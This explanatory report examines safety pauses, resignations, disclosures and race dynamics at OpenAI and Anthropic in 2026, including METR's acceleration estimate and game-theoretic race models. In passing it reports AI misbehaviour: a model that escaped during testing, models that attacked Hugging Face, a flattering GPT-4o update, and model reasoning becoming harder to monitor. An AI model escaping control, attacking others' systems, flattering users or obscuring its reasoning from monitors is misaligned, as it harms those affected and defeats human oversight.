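OpenAI announced another pause later that week. It covered more kinds of work than the first.

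| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible hacking ability | The escape on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Training, evaluation and any use with tools of the most capable models |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security; for the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | Proof that the fixes work, and more tests by people trying to break them |
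| Effect on releases | None expected on the next models | GPT-6.1 put on hold |

杨 reports that OpenAI had suspended the release of GPT-6.1. If so, safety work was now delaying a nearly finished product, which the August pause was not expected to do. OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with changes to improve the model's behaviour. This presumably meant discarding much of the computation already done.

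Stopping evaluations also creates a safety risk. Staff cannot learn how dangerous a model is without testing it, so a long pause would leave them knowing less about whatever they release next. A pause seems acceptable while the tests themselves are the hazard, provided that the launch is also delayed.

### The chief scientist's case for slowing down

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the industry should slow down. His essay, *An Alien Mind*, appeared on the company's website on 6 September, three days after Astra's release. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the essay's central claim that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree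 on shared safety standards.

Pachocki argues that models' capabilities are improving faster than the methods for controlling their behavior and detecting misbehavior. If that continues, each new model will be harder to control than the last, and a company will eventually be training a model it cannot reliably monitor. Pachocki doesn't claim that this has happened yet, and the phrase "for much longer" is compatible with OpenAI having been right to release Astra three days earlier.

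Pachocki also addresses what he considers the best argument for continuing at speed. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he writes that the world will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. A company that stops may leave others to build the dangerous systems without the defences. But he warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing ahead "at all costs" absurd given the stakes.

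It remains unclear how a company should tell an urgent need for better defences from an excuse to hurry. A model that can secure a network can usually attack one too, and both uses depend on the same training. A shared standard might settle the question, for example by requiring monitors to catch a certain share of planted misbehaviour before a larger training run begins. Without one, each company decides for itself whether its reasons for hurrying are good.

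According to a second post that day, OpenAI's researchers were now getting 3.1 working days of labour from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on such agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. He might have been worried because, as agents do more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and people read a smaller share of the work.

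Pachocki's essay carries weight because he runs OpenAI's research and was arguing against the company's commercial interest. Altman called it important. Still, making a general call for slowdowns is easier than delaying a particular model, and a sceptic could read the essay as a request for rivals to slow down too. The second pause, two or three weeks later, is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to act on the essay. Neither the essay nor the pause is much evidence of what executives wrote to the two employees in the spring or earlier.

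### David Robinson's resignation

In early October David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, arguing that the company's culture "is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main criticism. He writes that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable.

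Robinson made this claim under his own name, and he was in an unusually good position to make it because he would have known when results arrived late or not at all. But in the quoted passages he objects to the whole method and doesn't describe a test that OpenAI skipped or a date that leaders refused to move.

OpenAI calls the method iterative deployment. The argument for it is that some problems appear only when many people use a model, so a company learns more from a series of modest releases than from waiting a long time to make a large one. One such problem was the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Robinson objects that the trade-off gets worse as the possible damage grows, because nobody can undo a successful attack on someone else's computers. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style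 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The Hugging Face breach, which Robinson cites, supports his argument, but not quite in the way his phrase suggests. It came from trial and error inside OpenAI's own laboratory, where the usual protection of a small first release does not apply, rather than from deploying a model to the public. OpenAI replied to the essay that it continues to improve its safety measures, which is probably true but doesn't address whether improving them after each failure is good enough.

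According to Axios, other senior people had already left by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had each led safety-related teams. They left around the time of the dispute over the preparedness team. Unless their reasons are known, the departures mainly show that OpenAI lost a lot of experience in a year when it needed it.

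### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has repeatedly denied that.

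Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was working with other AI companies on an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

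Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it did not. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They point out that the resulting article undermined their own work.

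Their account is much more detailed than the company's public one, and they gave facts under their own names that OpenAI could check. But they are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI may have records that it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. Korbak's case depends on what the policy allowed when he shared something with METR, so a dated copy of the policy and a list of what he shared would largely settle it. In Wang's case, there should be records of both the IT request and the message to the executive.

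The letter contains no claim about release deadlines. The three write that, until they were dismissed, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which is some evidence against a simple story of suppressed warnings. This is compatible with the Times' report, since an executive can let people object and then go ahead anyway. It suggests, though, that the two employees who sent the emails were not breaking a taboo.

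The letter is more informative about training. OpenAI's new protections rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this is becoming less reliable. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Pachocki has also publicly called this kind of monitoring "fragile". In the letter, the three urge OpenAI not to develop models that are even harder to monitor. If a manager overrode objections like these because such a model was faster or more capable, that would be a very clear case of training pressure, but nobody has reported this at OpenAI so far.

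They also ask the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. With that access, evaluators could see which tests have monitors running and who decides to restart a test after an alarm, and could ask why without an executive's permission. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitments.

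## Anthropic in 2026: a changed safety pledge, faster progress and a delayed training run

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which has a reputation as the more cautious of the two companies. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Six months later, OpenAI paused its own training over the Hugging Face breach. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run, though apparently no rule required it to.

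### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures needed to keep the risk at each level acceptable. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it didn't have those measures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed that commitment (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

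The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It has sections on industry-wide safety recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own work, and risk reports with outside review. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors.

Suppose tests show that a half-trained model could help someone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic's security cannot yet stop thieves from copying the model. The old policy required the company to stop training until its security caught up. Under the new policy, it could probably continue if it judged that the benefits justified the risk, and explain its reasoning in a risk report.

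Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Shapero reports that the company had hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but this had not happened. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

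Critics thought Anthropic was giving in to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic confirmed that competition was a reason for the change, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the change was wise.

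A reasonable argument for flexible rules is that AI changes quickly, so a company that binds itself years ahead may end up spending staff time on a requirement that no longer reduces risk. But an evaluator who wants to stop a training run is in a much stronger position if they can point to a fixed rule than if the policy is to weigh pros and cons.

The case against pausing alone depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, and nobody can measure either well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops.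 But by staying, Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 percentage points, whoever gets there first, stopping is better.

Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that accelerating the field to spread these practices is a poor bargain if even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

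The policy change is a documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence of pressure to train models faster, because the company attributed the change to its rivals and did not mention leaders pushing staff into a training run that the staff considered risky. To show that the change affected the company's work, someone would have to identify a model that the old rule would have stopped. The change also removes a promise that employees could have reported the company for breaking under California's SB 53.

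### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). In the post's opening lines, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026).

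Coxon made this claim under his own name and was well placed to make it. Pretraining researchers see how large the planned runs are and how soon they start, and he could compare two companies from the inside. The warning could also have lowered the value of any Anthropic shares he held. He was probably less well placed to know how senior leaders weighed safety against speed.

Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He presumably meant a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Senior employees rarely endorse a departing colleague's accusation, so it is hard to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected researcher. Still, the two men agreed that what the company is doing is dangerous, and people can share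 that judgement without having seen any particular decision go wrong.

Coxon's accusation, like Jan Leike's in 2024, concerns a company's whole direction. For GPT-4o, there were also accounts of a fixed launch date and a refused request for more time. The evidence about Anthropic shows competition and staff fears, including those in the Axios report of November, but no order to move a date or overrule a safety team. This could be because Anthropic's leaders behave better, or because employees who trust their leaders' intentions are slower to take complaints to reporters.

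### How METR measured the acceleration

Two months after Coxon warned of "self-improving" AI, there was outside evidence of it. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research.

METR's staff worked on the question for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

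The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. To use invented numbers, if the best score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points in the next year, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, and that year would have brought almost as much improvement as two years at the old rate.

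METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. To explain that gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which could exaggerate the later speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Overall, METR settled on about twice the old rate, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

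Adding recent unreleased models changed the estimate, which had been about 1.7 without them, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that with public models alone, a sceptic could still have argued that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the 80% estimate to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.

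Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check that evidence for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could say it found none that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further.

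The reason for the redactions is believable, because a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace would be very useful to a rival. The same reason would also justify withholding much that might embarrass the company. METR says much of the hidden material could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

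Anthropic had discussed the acceleration in its August risk report. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

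METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

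The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had set a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the July version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November.

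The public sentence in August was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate but left out a doubt that the company had put in writing. This is documented evidence that the public account was one-sided. It doesn't show who chose the wording or whether they wanted to avoid admitting that the threshold was close. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions.

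In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, it said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

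A statement in a securities filing deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue if the filing is misleading. But the wording also lets Anthropic avoid saying that its August report was wrong, since if expected progress is enough to meet the threshold, no model that existed in July need have crossed it. METR measured progress that had already happened, so the company and its evaluator agree more about the threshold than about the evidence.

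Faster progress alone doesn't show that leaders are pressing staff, who may just have better tools. But if models improve twice as fast, a six-week evaluation holds up as much progress as a twelve-week one did before, so an executive who worries about rivals has more reason to shorten it. A company that agrees to a delay also gives up more progress than it used to.

### The November slowdown

On 30 November Amodei published the details of a three-part slowdown. The first part was a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, partly to improve the protection of the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

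The second part is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. It is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and it also gives staff time to study the new model before they use it for that research.

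The third concerns releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists paused model launches among the company's voluntary measures. Anthropic is holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is the opposite of release pressure, at least for now. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the pause had not yet lasted long enough to hurt the company much.

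The essay also shows how competition limits what the company will do alone. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period inadequate and argues that a company which might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's February argument about pausing alone would justify the shorter period, but it also means that Amodei is accepting less time than he considers desirable.

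### How much time it buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a computer model of AI progress. In the model, the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

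| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

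Two or three days is about 5–7% of the six weeks. The figure is low because staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments during the delay, so the run should start in January with a better recipe than it would have had in November. The waiting period also has a limited effect because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

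Häggström makes a cruder estimate, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. The estimated delay therefore depends heavily on whether work really stops during the wait. None of these numbers is precise, and the two sets of results could share the same mistakes because everything in the table comes from the AI Futures Project's model.

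The two-to-three-day estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay will noticeably postpone dangerous AI. It is less relevant to Amodei's stated purpose, which was to have better security and alignment in place before the next model exists. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights could matter a lot if it prevented a theft. Lifland's deeper objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei seems to think that good choices at home could achieve most of that reduction.

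### Was the delay real?

Some readers doubted Anthropic's motive for the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway, in which case it would have given up very little. Another noted that the delay would end around the time a new Congress took office.

Others found the announcement more convincing. The commenter who gave the 80% and 60% figures said that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a sacrifice. Another thought that faking a delay after such a public statement would be reckless, because an employee would probably expose it.

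Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which gives no reason for the rise. A safety measure can be both sincere and good for business, so the rise proves little about motive. But it weakens the argument that the delay must have been sincere because it was expensive.

An internal schedule from before the decision would be much better evidence. The delay was real if the schedule shows a run planned for November with chips reserved for it, but the sceptics are right if it shows post-training on those chips until January. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have access similar to an employee's, and they could check the schedule without publishing anything useful to a rival. They could also record which security and alignment requirements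 the company had set for January, and whether it had met them when pretraining began.

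## What pushes companies to train and release faster, and what holds them back

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to speed up its research. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every AI company to wait much longer. Researchers have tried to explain gaps like this with mathematical models of races, in which every competitor might prefer a slower race but would lose by slowing down alone.

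### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins at a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

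A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own level.

In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two companies start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how able either of them is. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so this adds about 0.009 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens half the time, and this takes away about 0.005. The company is better off cutting, and its rival can make the same calculation. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5,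 where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each company's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 at complete safety.

In general, the equilibrium safety level here is µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of companies. A third company would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, and five companies would make it 80%. With two companies, either halving the enmity or doubling µ removes the danger entirely. Doubling µ works because ability then counts for more, so a company gains less by skimping on safety.

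The chance of disaster also depends on what the companies know about each other. These are the chances for two companies with µ = 1, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each company knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

Safety is highest when companies don't know their own or each other's ability, because a company that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest company always wins, but the highest safety level it can maintain is its lead divided by the level of enmity between companies. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second company could benefit from skimping on safety to overtake it. Executives make a similar argument when they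 say their company must stay ahead to be careful.

The set-up assumes one race with one winner, in which each team decides once, whereas AI companies release models every few months and can respond to each other. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never meant to release. It treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it can't show a leader overruling staff. Nobody has measured e or µ for real companies. The calculation gives a reason why sensible executives might hurry, but it isn't evidence that any of them did.

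### When competitors can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. Risk arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. If it is moderate, the firms can settle into either racing or slowing down together, depending on what each expects of the other. In one moderate-risk example, a leader that slows down briefly against a rival that keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the race going, even though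 both firms would prefer to slow down together.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. If a firm can hide new abilities for a while before deploying them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so at moderate risk pacing may survive only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, because each team in their model decides once and can use it only to work out how much safety to drop. When firms keep responding to each other, each can also use information to notice that the other has stopped holding back. This seems closer to the situation in 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic both keeping their strongest models unreleased.

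*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between three companies with a rule that sets the same pace for all three. In the race, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous the real race is. Under the rule, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

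The gap arises because each company bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds but gets all the benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of becoming the market leader. So it accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together. The race takes about 28 months with two companies and under 15 with four. A rule that applies to every company achieves much more than one company's restraint.

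Safety requirements also reduce risk less than one might expect if they don't limit speed. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, companies respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's unsafe choice in the next, though a game can't reproduce the stakes of a real launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing endangers the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

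### Money, rankings and shares

An abstract wish to beat a rival has to become a date or a number before it can affect a training team.

Customers can switch chatbots in a minute. A goal such as OpenAI's 5% rise in daily users could become a training team's target for how often users return, and the team could then give more weight to the answers users like. Nobody has published a good measure of how much a head start is worth. In Gan's calculation, each month of lead improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, but he chose that figure to make the race match the assumed speed rather than taking it from sales data.

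Benchmark rank is relative, so a team can miss its target because a competitor launches a higher-scoring model, even if its own model hasn't got worse. Rank can matter commercially, as Meta evidently believed when it advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena. OpenAI's "code red" memo also mentioned the LMArena ranking. A company could respond by giving its training team a required score or ordering it to finish before a rival's expected launch.

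Spending on computing power also creates deadlines. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Those plans may have changed, but a company with anything like that gap between commitments and revenue needs new products that sell. Chips also cost about the same whether they are training a model or waiting for a security review. A company that pays a hypothetical $10 billion a year for chips would waste more than $1.1 billion by leaving them idle for six weeks. The chips' arrival date can easily become the deadline for starting the next training run, whether or not the monitoring is ready. Anthropic could reduce this cost during its own six-week delay because it kept running smaller experiments.

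Staff who are paid in shares may feel pressure to release faster even without orders from above. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares and a successful launch would raise their value by $200,000. Asking for another month of tests puts that gain at risk, at least for a while. The engineer could lose far more in a serious accident, so shares also give staff a reason to be careful. But the launch is only weeks away, the accident may never happen, and people often give too little weight to rare losses.

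Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI decided to wait. In July, CNBC asked Altman whether OpenAI would go ahead with an offering that year, and he answered "I don't know" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). A listed company reports its results every quarter. If its forecast for the spring assumes income from a new model, managers can work back from the end of the quarter to a deadline for training.

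Being listed can also slow a company down. Preparing to sell shares led Anthropic to disclose how close it was to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and its shares rose when it delayed pretraining, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution. OpenAI avoids quarterly reporting by waiting to list, but it still has to impress private investors, which is reportedly why it hurried o1 in 2024. The share offerings are a plausible source of pressure, but there is no direct evidence of this so far, and no traceable report connects either company's plans to a particular training date.

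### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The companies' written rules also address competition. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model rated "High" or "Critical" without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

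Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests about biology and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Someone who wants help with a weapon will probably use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filter prevents little harm while annoying legitimate biologists. Under the clause, OpenAI could loosen its filters to block, for example, 70% of dangerous requests if it met the conditions.

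The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it assumes that attackers can easily switch chatbots. Some will use only the one they already know, and every additional weakly protected model gives attackers another chance. The rival may also repair its filters a month later, and the clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to return to 95%. OpenAI itself decides whether the increase in risk is "meaningful". The condition about staying ahead of the rival prevents a complete race to the bottom, but the least careful company can still influence how careful the others are.

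The public might not hear about every effect of competition on safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews, but the duty to acknowledge a change publicly appears only in the section on marginal risk. A reviewer could therefore find a launch acceptable partly because of the risk that rivals' models already pose, without formally lowering any requirement.

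Similar provisions are common. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards in such a case, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could take Meta's own out of that category without any separate exception.

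Since February 2026, competition has affected Anthropic's promises about pausing development as well as its safeguards, and in this respect Anthropic goes further than OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

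OpenAI seems never to have publicly acknowledged using its clause. It was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking and announced stronger safeguards, according to its post on the model. The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). A useful test of the new version will be whether it requires OpenAI to announce every decision that relies on a rival's behaviour.

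### Lawsuits, customers and disclosure law

Lawsuits can make hurried decisions expensive. If the cases over harm linked to ChatGPT go ahead, lawyers may obtain the emails and test logs from its launches. This gives executives a reason not to overrule an evaluator in writing, but they could respond by keeping fewer written records as easily as by allowing longer tests. Courts are also slow, and by the time one rules on GPT-4o, OpenAI will probably have made dozens of similar decisions.

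Customers respond much faster, but only to faults they notice and dislike. Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but users had liked the same model during the trial. The scandal over sexualised images did not stop Grok from gaining users. Customers are even less able to judge whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has more at stake and can demand evidence of testing, so the need to keep customers' trust probably restrains AI companies most when they sell agents to businesses.

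Disclosure law can change which risks a company has to examine. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, a closely related risk. OpenAI probably brought the subject back because of the EU's code of practice. A poor result would not necessarily stop a launch, but the company now has to explain how it handles the risk, and staff can compare that explanation with what happens.

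### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

The US government intervened more directly in June 2026. The Information reported that on 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would first go to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

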